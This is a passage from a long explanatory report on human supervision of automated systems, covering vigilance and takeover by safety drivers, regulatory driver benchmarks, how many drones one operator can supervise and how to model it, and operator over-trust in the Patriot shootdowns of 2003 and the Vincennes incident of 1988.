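| Later, with a stricter threshold | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
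| Later, looking away for a third of events | 56% | 11% | 1.4 | 0.5 |

A tester who records only hits cannot tell the stricter threshold from the lower sensitivity, because the observer misses 31% of signals in both cases. An observer who looks away appears to have a mixture of the two, although he judges every event he sees as well as before.

Researchers have argued for sixty years about which of these changes causes the decrement. Most reviews in the 1970s favoured a stricter threshold as the explanation. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority. Critics replied that false alarms in many modern experiments are already close to zero, so a stricter threshold reduces only the hits, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. In 2022, Román-Caballero and colleagues reanalysed a large dataset with a method that allows for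 lapses of attention, and found that lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement*, which reviews this dispute, concludes that a single explanation is unlikely to cover every task.

If operators have become reluctant to intervene, a company can stop penalising them for unnecessary takeovers. If they have lost sensitivity to hazards, shorter watches and more conspicuous hazards should help. If their attention lapses, the company needs a camera that checks where they are looking.

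### Why a more reliable car can have a less ready supervisor

People respond less readily to rare signals, and it can be rational to do so. Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of targets in a visual task from 2% to 36% of events, and found that hits and false alarms both rose with it. In signal detection theory, an ideal observer with a d′ of 2 who minimizes errors, counting misses and false alarms equally, would catch 76% of targets when they make up 36% of events. At 2%, the same observer would catch only 17%, because a lower threshold would add more false alarms than hits. Missing a pedestrian is far worse than braking unnecessarily, so a driver should use a much lower threshold than this observer, but a driver who has never seen the system fail has little reminder of that.

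Uber's operators seldom saw dangerous failures. By the time of the crash, the company's cars had driven the test route about 50,000 times. Company records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents while the automated system was driving, and in 33 of them another vehicle struck the Uber car.

Suppose a driving system fails 100 times in a million miles and its operator misses 5% of these failures, so five go unhandled. Engineers then reduce the failures to ten, but the operator has grown used to smooth driving and misses 40% of them, so four go unhandled. These figures are invented, but they show how an operator who is less ready to intervene can cancel most of the benefit of a tenfold reduction in failures.

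Staged failures can distort a trial, but they may help in training. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who practise with frequent signals still perform better when signals become rare.

### The driver who must take over

The human driver has two roles in the approval of automated cars. One is to take over when the system reaches its limits. Researchers usually study this in driving simulators. A participant reads or plays a game while the car drives, an alert sounds, and the researchers measure how long the participant takes to resume control.

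Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 such studies in 2019. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Urgency explains part of this spread. When Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to resume control with no emergency ahead, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. As with pilots' reaction times, the average is a poor guide to how long the slowest people take. It also doesn't show whether a driver who has grasped the wheel understands the traffic.

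UN Regulation 157 was the first international regulation for approving cars that let the driver stop watching the road. It covers automated lane-keeping on motorways and similar roads, originally at up to 60 km/h and since 2023 at up to 130 km/h. When the system reaches a limit, it issues a transition demand and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, the car brings itself to a stop or another low-risk state, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before it begins, except in a severe failure. Ten seconds was enough for most drivers in the experiments but not all, so the automatic stop is still needed.

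The Tempe operator would have passed a simple takeover test. Earlier on the same trip, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, which is close to the average in experiments. But this shows only that she responded to an alert. In the crash, the first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and until then Uber relied on her to notice the hazard herself.

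### The driver as a yardstick

Regulators also use an imaginary driver to decide which crashes an automated car should avoid. Regulation 157 requires the car to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the regulation provides two computer models to separate preventable from unpreventable situations in three types of motorway event, such as another car cutting in.

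The simpler model has fixed parameters. The driver starts to assess the risk when the other car's centre has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The assessment takes 0.4 seconds, and braking begins 0.75 seconds after that. Braking takes 0.6 seconds to build up to 0.774 g, or 7.59 metres per second squared.

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and another car moves into its lane at a steady 30 km/h. The gap closes at 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second. The model driver needs the following distance to avoid a collision:

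- Before braking starts: 8.33 × (0.4 + 0.75) = 9.6 metres
- While the braking builds up: 8.33 × 0.6 − 7.59 × 0.6² / 6 = 4.5 metres
- At full braking, from the remaining closing speed of 6.06 metres per second: 6.06² / (2 × 7.59) = 2.4 metres

The total is 16.5 metres. If the gap is 20 metres when the risk assessment starts, the crash counts as preventable and the automated car must avoid it. At 14 metres, the model driver would crash too. A driver who noticed the other car one second later would need nearly 25 metres.

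Human drivers sometimes do better than these models. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* compared the two in 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in. One model generally braked later than the drivers had and crashed in three cases where they had not. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because a set of near-crashes excludes every driver who failed to avoid the collision. Even so, a model meant to represent a careful driver should not brake later than ordinary motorists, because an automated car could then meet the benchmark and still crash where people would not.

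Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses as a benchmark a model of a sober driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. The model's reaction time varies with how quickly the situation departs from what a driver would expect. In 2022, Waymo reported that in simulations of 16 situations based on fatal crashes in Arizona, the model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's system avoided 75%. Because Waymo built both, outside evaluators need to check the model as carefully as they check the system.

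### Whether an idealised driver is the right comparison

One could argue that a self-driving car deserves approval once it is safer than the average driver, because real drivers send messages, get tired and sometimes drink. If regulators wait until it matches an always attentive driver, people will die in crashes that earlier approval would have prevented.

The average crash rate of human drivers is a serious benchmark for deciding when to allow automated cars in large numbers. But it includes drunk and reckless driving, so a careful driver who switches to a car that merely beats the average could be worse off. Fatal crashes are also so rare that a new system needs an enormous mileage before its rate is informative. Comparison with an idealised driver can be used to assess a single situation immediately. In Tempe, the software failed by the standard of an attentive driver, a failure that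 comparison with the actual operator would excuse.

The idealised driver can also be too lenient a standard. A machine with radar and laser sensors monitors the road continuously and should sometimes outperform any human. The simpler UN model covers only the last moments before a collision, although a good driver would often have slowed down earlier. The idealised driver therefore makes sense as a minimum standard for each situation, alongside crash rates from actual use, but it is a poor predictor of how a supervisor will behave. Uber assumed its operators would behave like this attentive driver when it counted on them to recognise every hazard that the software missed.

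### Driver monitoring and remote supervision in 2025 and 2026

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also limited driving to four hours per shift and required a break after two. Attention usually declines within half an hour, long before that break.

Similar cameras are now common in ordinary cars. Since July 2026, the European Union has required all new cars to have a distraction warning. Above 50 km/h, it sounds when the driver has looked away for 3.5 seconds. In Tempe, such a warning would have sounded about 2.5 seconds before impact, just early enough for a driver with quick reactions to brake. It would also have sounded earlier in the trip, which might have done more good.

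The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, which help with steering and speed, keeps the driver responsible and requires the driver to monitor the road and the system at all times. Few people can do this on a long, uneventful drive, so the regulation also requires the car to detect when drivers disengage and to warn them.

Some companies have moved the supervisor out of the driver's seat. Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. Waymo's cars carry no supervisor. Their software can request advice from remote staff on a confusing scene, but it keeps control of the car. Germany has allowed people to drive cars remotely in approved areas since December 2025. Remote drivers depend on a video link that can lag or fail, and remote staff may have to divide their attention among several vehicles.

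UN negotiators have also been working on a wider regulation for automated driving systems, which they aimed to complete in 2026. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* keeps the competent and careful driver as a general standard but doesn't prescribe a single model of this driver. Manufacturers would have to explain how they define the driver and allow for differences between countries.

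## How many drones one operator can supervise

Many organisations that use drones would like one person to supervise several, because employing an operator for every aircraft is expensive. *GURU* (2026) reports that under US civil rules, nobody may control more than one small drone at a time without a waiver, or serve as pilot in command or visual observer for more than one. Yet in a US military research trial in 2021, one person directed about 100 air and ground robots. How many drones an operator can handle depends mostly on how often each one needs attention, how long the operator takes to give it, and how long a drone can safely wait.

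### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can control effectively. The usual estimate, which researchers first devised for ground robots, needs two measurements. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator takes to bring it back to that level, which includes finding out what is wrong, deciding what to do and sending the command. While one drone works alone, the operator can help others one after another. Neglect time divided by interaction time gives the number of others, and the first drone adds one:

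Fan-out = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

Suppose a drone can manage alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention. The operator can help six others in those 60 seconds and return to the first drone just as it needs help again, so the fan-out is 60 / 10 + 1 = 7.

The formula works only if the drones are alike, work independently and need help in turn at even intervals, and if the operator never pauses. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, call the result an ideal upper bound. Even this bound depends on what the tester considers acceptable. If a drone may circle uselessly for a minute before it counts as failing, its neglect time is a minute longer.

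Cummings and Mitchell add the time that a drone spends waiting for the operator:

Fan-out = (neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time)) + 1

Adding 10 seconds of waiting to the example reduces the number of drones one operator can supervise from seven to four (60 / (10 + 10) + 1 = 4).

A drone may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one, or it may wait because the operator has lost situation awareness and does not realise that it needs help. The formula treats both delays alike, but they can have very different consequences. Suppose the operator responds at once to nine calls for help in ten and overlooks the tenth for two minutes. The average wait is 12 seconds and the fan-out is 3.7, the same as if every drone had waited 12 seconds. Most drones can survive 12 seconds, but two minutes may be long enough to lose one. The two delays also need different remedies.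 Quicker interactions or a second operator will shorten a queue, while an alert can help only if the operator has overlooked the drone.

To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. Most participants were officers or officer cadets, and none had operated drones in service. Each completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Each participant used one of four displays, which ranged from a table of text to a system that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

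Lost situation awareness accounted for 63% of waiting in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones. When the researchers put the waits from the busier sessions into the formula, the estimated fan-out fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The drop was smallest for the most automated system, but automation had not removed the problem.

Only three people used each display, so these percentages are rough. The software also recorded a loss of awareness whenever a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing, so an operator who had noticed the problem and was thinking about it would have counted as unaware.

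The experiment could not measure how long operators took to reorient themselves after switching drones, because the software counted this as part of interaction time. The display probably affects how long reorientation takes. *FleetScape* (2026), which proposes a mixed-reality map table for supervising drone fleets, notes that operators often have to piece together separate camera feeds, flight data and flat maps, and mentally rotate one view to match another.

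### How busy an operator can be

Utilisation is the share of time an operator spends actively engaged in a task. The original fan-out formula assumes 100% utilisation. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance was significantly worse above 70%. In the example, each drone takes up 10 seconds of every 70, or 14% of the operator's time. Four drones would take up 57% and five 71%, so the operator could supervise four without exceeding 70%.

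*Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* describes an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain in which operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk missiles in flight. The operators made high-level plans and did not steer. With 16 missiles, their performance and situation awareness were significantly worse than with 8 or 12, and the time they spent engaged in the task had reached its maximum. This happened whether new targets appeared every two or four minutes. Studies of air traffic control found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft, but Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan warn against applying these results widely.

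A limit on utilisation is easier to transfer to another system than a limit of 16 vehicles, because it accounts for how much time each vehicle needs. But utilisation measures only time, so ten seconds spent approving a routine turn count the same as ten seconds spent deciding whether to fire. Very low utilisation is also risky, because operators with little to do can become bored and complacent, as drivers do in cars that seldom fail. Evaluators should therefore look for a range in which operators perform well, rather than assume that performance is steady up to 70% utilisation and then collapses.

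### Simulating the queue

The fan-out formula uses average times, while more elaborate models follow the operator's work from moment to moment. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) distinguishes computational models, which a tester can run through particular scenarios, from formal models, which can be used to prove that a property holds in every situation the model covers. Four approaches are relevant to drone operators.

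| Type of model | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Queueing model or discrete-event simulation | How often vehicles need help, how long each task takes, which task the operator does first | Utilisation, waiting times, missed deadlines |
| Markov model | The operator's possible states, such as rested or tired, and the chance of each result in each state | Probability that a mission succeeds, and the plan that makes success most likely |
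| Cognitive architecture | The task, the display, the operator's knowledge, and general assumptions about memory and speed | A timed sequence of actions, including some errors |
| Language model | A written description of the task and the choices so far | The next choice, or a whole simulated session |

A queueing model treats the operator as a clerk and the drones as customers who keep coming back. Keep the averages of 60 seconds alone and 10 seconds of attention, but let the individual times vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). If the operator helps the drones in the order in which they call, standard queueing formulas give these results:

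| Drones | Operator's utilisation | Average wait in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 5 seconds |
| 5 | 64% | 8 seconds |
| 6 | 74% | 12 seconds |
| 7 | 81% | 16 seconds |
| 10 | 96% | 35 seconds |

The revised fan-out formula treats waiting time as a fixed input, but the wait grows with the number of drones, as the table shows. Using the wait for four drones, the formula gives a limit of 4.9 drones, so one operator can manage four. Using the wait for five lowers the limit to 4.3, so five are too many. The table still assumes that the operator notices every call immediately.

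A discrete-event simulation can handle more complicated cases. It generates events one at a time, such as a new target or a lost radio link, and tracks what the operator is doing when each occurs. The vehicles can be of different types, and some tasks can take priority over others. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a test bed of this kind, originally from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which one operator supervises aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles.

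Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) checked such a simulation against the behaviour of 74 people in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. They found that vehicles waited longer for attention when the operator's utilisation was high. When they built this relationship into the simulation, it matched the data more closely and made better predictions for other combinations of vehicles. The better predictions are more convincing than the closer match, because a model can often match the data used to adjust it.

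Simulations of this type can reproduce delays, including the rare long ones that an average hides. They don't reproduce wrong decisions, such as choosing a friendly target, unless the modeller specifies how often they happen. They can also leave out operators' learning. *Mixed Initiative Team Performance Assessment System (MITPAS) For Training and Operation* (Freedy, De Visser and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which 12 people each supervised an armed ground robot in simulation. When the robot aimed badly, they gradually learned to drive it closer to its targets, and their missions became shorter over five trials. They hardly improved with a robot of middling accuracy, perhaps because its faults were harder to recognise. Those who started with the worst robot also kept taking manual control of the better ones. An interaction time measured on the first trial would have been wrong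 by the fifth, and it would have depended on which robot the person had used before.

### Markov models of a tired operator

A Markov model represents an operator as being in one of several states and gives the probability of moving from each state to the next. These probabilities depend only on the current state, so the state must include anything about the past that matters, such as the number of tasks the operator has completed. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes such a model for a surveillance drone. Software flies the drone, while the operator steers the camera and interprets the pictures. The chance of a good picture depends on the operator's proficiency, whether workload is high or low, and a counter that represents fatigue.

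Feng, Humphrey, Topcu and colleagues introduced this approach in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting with Human Operators* (2015). They combined the operator model with a model of the drone and used a model checker, software that calculates the probability of a given outcome by working through every possible sequence of states. It can also find the flight plan that best suits a particular operator. *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (2021) adapts the case to weigh mission time against risk, using the model checker PRISM.

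A small invented example shows why fatigue matters more than averages suggest. A drone must photograph ten targets and can pass over each one at most twice. A rested operator gets a clear picture on 90% of passes and a tired one on 70%. If the number of passes were unlimited, the rested operator would need 1.1 per target on average and the tired one 1.4, which seems a modest difference. But the rested operator fails on both passes 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), and the tired one 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). The chance of photographing all ten targets is

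- 0.99¹⁰ = 90% for an operator who stays rested
- 0.99⁵ × 0.91⁵ = 59% for one who tires after the fifth target
- 0.91¹⁰ = 39% for one who is tired from the start

A planner could use this result to schedule the most important targets first or to change operators halfway through.

The model therefore includes errors and shows how they add up, but only errors whose probabilities the modeller has supplied. Model checking guarantees that the calculation is right given these probabilities, but not that they match how soon real operators tire. Feng and colleagues presented the surveillance mission as an illustration of their method, so anyone who wants to use the model for a real mission first has to measure how operators' accuracy changes over a shift.

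### Cognitive architectures

A cognitive architecture is a computer program that represents the parts of human thinking common to many tasks, such as memory, vision and choosing what to do next. The modeller adds what the operator knows about a particular task. Cummings and colleagues call such models "first principles" models and contrast them with reductionist models, which break the work into small tasks and estimate performance on each. First principles models can apply even to unexpected situations, but are often costly and difficult to develop.

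The best-known architecture is ACT-R, which John Anderson and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It represents knowledge of how to act as rules, such as "if a drone's battery is low, order it home", and carries out one rule at a time, by default every 50 milliseconds. Facts are in a separate memory, where each has a level of activation A that rises with use and fades with time. If a person used a fact t₁, t₂ and so on seconds ago, the basic version is

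A = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + …)

Probability of recall = 1 / (1 + e^((τ − A)/s))

where τ is the activation at which recall succeeds half the time and s is the amount of random variation. With τ = −2 and s = 0.4, chosen here for illustration, an operator who read a drone's altitude once has an 89% chance of remembering it after 10 seconds and 32% after 100 seconds. If the operator looked again 10 seconds ago, the chance at 100 seconds is 94%. The more drones there are, the longer the gap between looks, so forgetting increases without the modeller having to specify an error rate. In more detailed versions, the model may also recall a similar but wrong fact, for example another drone's altitude.

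Gluck and Pew's *Modeling Human Behavior with Integrated Cognitive Architectures* (2005) describes an unusually demanding test in which four teams, one using ACT-R, modelled people doing a simplified air traffic control task. After adjustment, the models matched data on how people learned part of the task, but they poorly predicted how the same people would handle new cases. They did better on the new cases only after the teams had seen those results and revised the models. A close match to existing data is therefore weak evidence that a model will be right about an untested design.

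An ACT-R model has also taken the place of a drone pilot. In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018), McNeese, Demir, Cooke and Myers had it work by text message with two people, who planned the route and took the photographs. These teams did about as well overall as all-human teams of similar experience, but processed targets less efficiently. This shows that the model could do the job, but validating it as an operator model would also require showing that it makes the same mistakes as people, at about the same rate.

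### Language models that imitate people

Language models make it easier to imitate operators, because a tester can describe a person and a situation and ask the model what that person would do, instead of writing rules for each task. The answers can mislead even when they are right on average. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton, Dorff and colleagues had ChatGPT answer political survey questions in the role of various Americans. The average answers were close to those of real respondents, but individual answers varied less, and the results changed with the wording of the prompt and from one month to another. A simulated group with too little variation would leave out the slow and careless operators, who matter most in a safety test.

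*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata, Bethge and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained specifically to imitate people. The researchers further trained an existing model, Llama 3.1, on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of the training data better than specialised cognitive models did. It also did well on some tasks that differed from those in its training.

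Several critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall strings of up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always choose a certain option. Centaur often kept giving the answers that people had given under the original instructions, which suggests that it had learned patterns in the data without understanding the task. The difference in memory matters here because a drone operator's memory limits are part of what the tester wants to simulate, even if a model built to predict choices need not share them.

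A third criticism, which matters even more for testing, is that Centaur's main validation had it predict a participant's next choice from that participant's real earlier choices. An operator simulation has to build on its own earlier choices, so small deviations can accumulate. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2025) found that Centaur predicted choices well, but that its behaviour diverged systematically from people's when it had to generate whole sessions. Centaur can therefore reproduce some human errors in tasks like those it was trained on, but this is little evidence that it can simulate an operator supervising drones for an hour. Its training tasks were mostly short laboratory experiments, and its direct output is only a choice, not how long the choice took.

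### One commander and a hundred robots

The strongest field evidence for a high ratio of drones to operators comes from Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on the programme's final exercise, held in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. A single swarm commander wearing a virtual-reality headset used drones and ground robots to search the town for coded tags that stood for intelligence, enemies and explosives.

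The team prepared a mission plan before the mission, and the commander then launched parts of it or ordered a tactic, such as surveying a building, instead of steering individual robots. Software picked suitable robots nearby, planned their routes and brought back drones with low batteries. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play. Fan-out in such a system is the number of groups or tactics. An operator who can handle seven groups of 15 drones supervises 105, but this advantage shrinks whenever individual drones need help.

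Adams and colleagues estimated commanders' workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. They classed 3.2% of 12,181 usable estimates as overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours. Adams reports that the overloads were frequent but lasted only a few minutes each. The commanders completed their missions.

These estimates are partly indirect. The commander was constantly watching a virtual town, but the researchers did not measure visual workload because eye-tracking equipment did not fit with the headset. They instead used an average value from IMPRINT, a modelling tool that assigns a load to each task and adds up the loads of simultaneous tasks. Both the IMPRINT model and the neural networks that converted sensor readings into workload came from a different supervision task. The noise meter also kept failing, so the researchers filled the gaps with random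 values based on the good readings. Adams and colleagues argue that average values are reasonable because all types of workload are unlikely to peak together. But a constant value for vision cannot show when the commander has too much to look at.

Only two people served as commanders. Both had helped develop the system, had worked on the project since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Other team members watched for safety in the field, changed batteries and revived drones that the simulated enemy had disabled, while the experimenter relayed radio messages. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had 81 to 93 physical robots and another 30 to 125 simulated ones. The exercise shows that one expert with a support crew can direct a swarm of this size. The researchers did not compare different swarm sizes under the same conditions, so the results cannot show whether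 the commander would have done better with 50 robots, or with a colleague.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a second OFFSET system, which was tested at the same exercise to see whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

### When the number of drones changes

Drones run out of power, crash or join a mission late, so an operator's workload can change abruptly. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), Hunt, Landowska and colleagues studied this with 34 online participants, who watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

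When the number of drones rose by two or four from one clip to the next, people tended to rate their workload the same as or lower than when the number stayed constant. When it fell by two, they tended to rate their workload the same or higher, as if some of the earlier effort remained. Accuracy showed no clear pattern after these smaller changes. After changes of eight or more, the differences in workload faded, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases.

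Hunt and colleagues think that a large change shocks operators, which resets their sense of workload. But they had predicted that larger jumps would move workload ratings further from the baseline, and the ratings moved closer to it. The differences were small and, with 16 people in one study and 18 in the other, may also be partly due to chance. The accuracy result is more useful to testers, because a trial with a constant 20 drones could miss the errors people make just after the number jumps from 8 to 20.

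The participants had nothing to control, and the researchers note that software could do most of this monitoring. The study therefore shows how well people keep track of a changing swarm, but it does not establish how many drones a working operator can supervise.

### What a model can settle before a trial

A model is most useful for ruling designs out. If the queueing calculation gives 96% utilisation for an operator with ten drones, even with perfect attention, there is little reason to test that design with people. A model can also show which measurement matters most. In the original example, shortening the interaction time from 10 seconds to 5 raises the simple fan-out from 7 to 13, while letting each drone run unattended for 10 seconds longer raises it only to 8. A model can also identify conditions that a trial should include, such as two drones failing together near the end of a shift,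 which might not happen by chance in a week of testing.

Models of the machines are easier to check than models of their operators. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) describes how the team used simulations before the final exercise to keep its robots from blocking one another, and later compared the simulations with field data. Researchers could check a model of a commander's waiting times the same way if they recorded those times in the field and held back some of the data to test the model's predictions.

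A model cannot show how often operators will overlook a drone if nobody has measured it. Before a trial, a tester can only guess, because the answer depends on the display, the training and the people. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, delays from overlooked drones mattered more than any other delay. A model also cannot be expected to reveal a use of the system that its designers did not imagine. In the experiment's busier sessions, operators whose display warned of busy periods and recommended schedule changes became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, lost track of the drones and struggled to control even the four they had. Cummings and Mitchell had predicted that this display would keep operators aware by keeping them involved, so a simulation based on their prediction would have favoured it.

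## Air-defence crews: the Patriot in 2003 and the Vincennes in 1988

An operator who overlooks a drone often only delays the mission, but an air-defence crew's mistake can kill people, whether the crew wrongly fires or wrongly holds back. The crew may have a minute to decide whether an approaching object is an enemy. In 2003, US Army crews using the Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft after accepting the system's incorrect classification of them as missiles. In 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but the crew lost track of that information and reported a diving fighter.

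### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can shoot them down with interceptor missiles. During the invasion of Iraq its job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Department of Defense. But batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters.

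Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. As the pilot began to descend, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

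The crew had followed their rules of engagement and their training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not the particular threats Iraq posed or false alarms. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. The board called the crew fully trained, although The Register (2004) quoted a description of the US troops as inexperienced. More of the same training would probably not have helped, because the crew had done what the Army taught them.

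On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board states that Patriot classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile, so the F/A-18 must have been the supposed ballistic missile. The board's full report is secret. Its public summary gives no timeline for this incident, but it states that, in general, Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and crews learned to trust the software. That makes sense in a heavy missile attack, when people are too slow to examine every target.

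Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, argue that both crews had time to examine the track, conclude that it was not a missile, and either stop the engagement or destroy the interceptors in flight. They blame training that taught operators to trust the system even when it reported something unusual. The British finding about delay supports them, at least for the Tornado. But a crew that believes a missile is heading for its radar risks its life by waiting, and the crews probably felt they had less time than an investigator would think.

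The Army had some warning. Razin and Alexander describe repeated close calls with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War and an unpublished report that predicted more trouble. They draw on *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with decades of Patriot experience. The Army knew that Patriot's autonomous mode had problems against aircraft, but considered it suitable for missile defence under human oversight. But the crews responsible for that oversight had learned to trust the software.

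### Two errors in 41,000 flights

During the 30-day campaign, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so 18% of the 11 targets they fired at were friendly. The "missile" label was therefore much less reliable than the error rate per flight suggests. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and a tester who scored the system by flights would have counted about one error in 20,000 and called it almost perfect. The "anti-radiation missile" label may have been even less reliable than the "missile" label, since the Defense Science Board's summary mentions no genuine attack by an anti-radiation missile.

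According to Razin and Alexander, the tests against aircraft before the war consisted of a few intercept flights, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated trajectories. If there were 500 simulated flights and errors occurred at random, on average once in 20,500 flights, the chance of seeing even one error would be about 2%. For a 95% chance of seeing one, the Army would have needed about 61,000 flights.

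Errors like these are systematic. The Tornado had a dead transponder, was descending, and came within range of a battery that was cut off from the wider radar picture. A tester who combined these conditions might have found the problem quickly. Razin and Alexander note that many of the wartime flights had features that none of the test flights had, so adding unusual test flights would have helped much more than adding more of the same kind.

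### Bias or broken equipment?

The British board listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, and firing doctrine and training together were only one of them. There is a strong case that faulty identification equipment was the main cause. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning, and the board concluded that if the aircraft had replied to Patriot's encrypted query, it would not have been misclassified or engaged. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but this battery had not loaded it.

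The Defense Science Board judged that encrypted IFF had performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. If friendly transponders often fail, a missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, so a well-informed operator would have given it less weight than the software did.

Missing communications equipment also mattered. It was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The British board thought that with a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were also very broad, because they covered models from all over the world, and the rules of engagement did not stop a crew from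 firing in self-defence at a friendly aircraft that met those criteria.

Razin and Alexander believe that either shooting would have been prevented if any one of its contributing factors had been absent. Over-reliance can explain why the crew did not catch the machine's error, but not why the machine made it. "Bias" may also be the wrong word for a habit that the Army deliberately taught. A crew with no personal leaning towards automation might well have fired too, given the same orders and blank radio. In that case, screening out overly trusting operators would have achieved little, while different doctrine, a working transponder or a data link could have saved the aircraft.

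### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

On the morning of 3 July 1988, Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran used for both civil and military aircraft. It had some 290 people aboard. Its route led towards the Vincennes, which was in a gunfight with small Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf. About seven minutes after take-off, the ship shot the airliner down with two missiles.

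For the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Navy officers could compare the crew's testimony with data tapes from Aegis, the system that links the ship's radar, displays and weapons.

| | Aegis tapes | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, about 12,400 feet when the captain turned the firing key | Descending, about 7,800 feet |
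| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Transponder code | Mode III, 6760 | Mode II, 1100, and Mode III, 6675 |
| Identity | "Unknown, assumed enemy", as entered by an operator | Iranian F-14 fighter |

The Mode II code probably came from a real signal. Military aircraft use this mode, and the crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s sent code 1100. The identification supervisor saw the code briefly on a separate IFF readout, which showed replies from a range he had to set by hand. He left the range set on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Signals could travel unusually far in that day's atmospheric conditions, so he may well have received a reply from a military aircraft on the ground there. The main system, which matches each code to a track, never recorded Mode II for the airliner.

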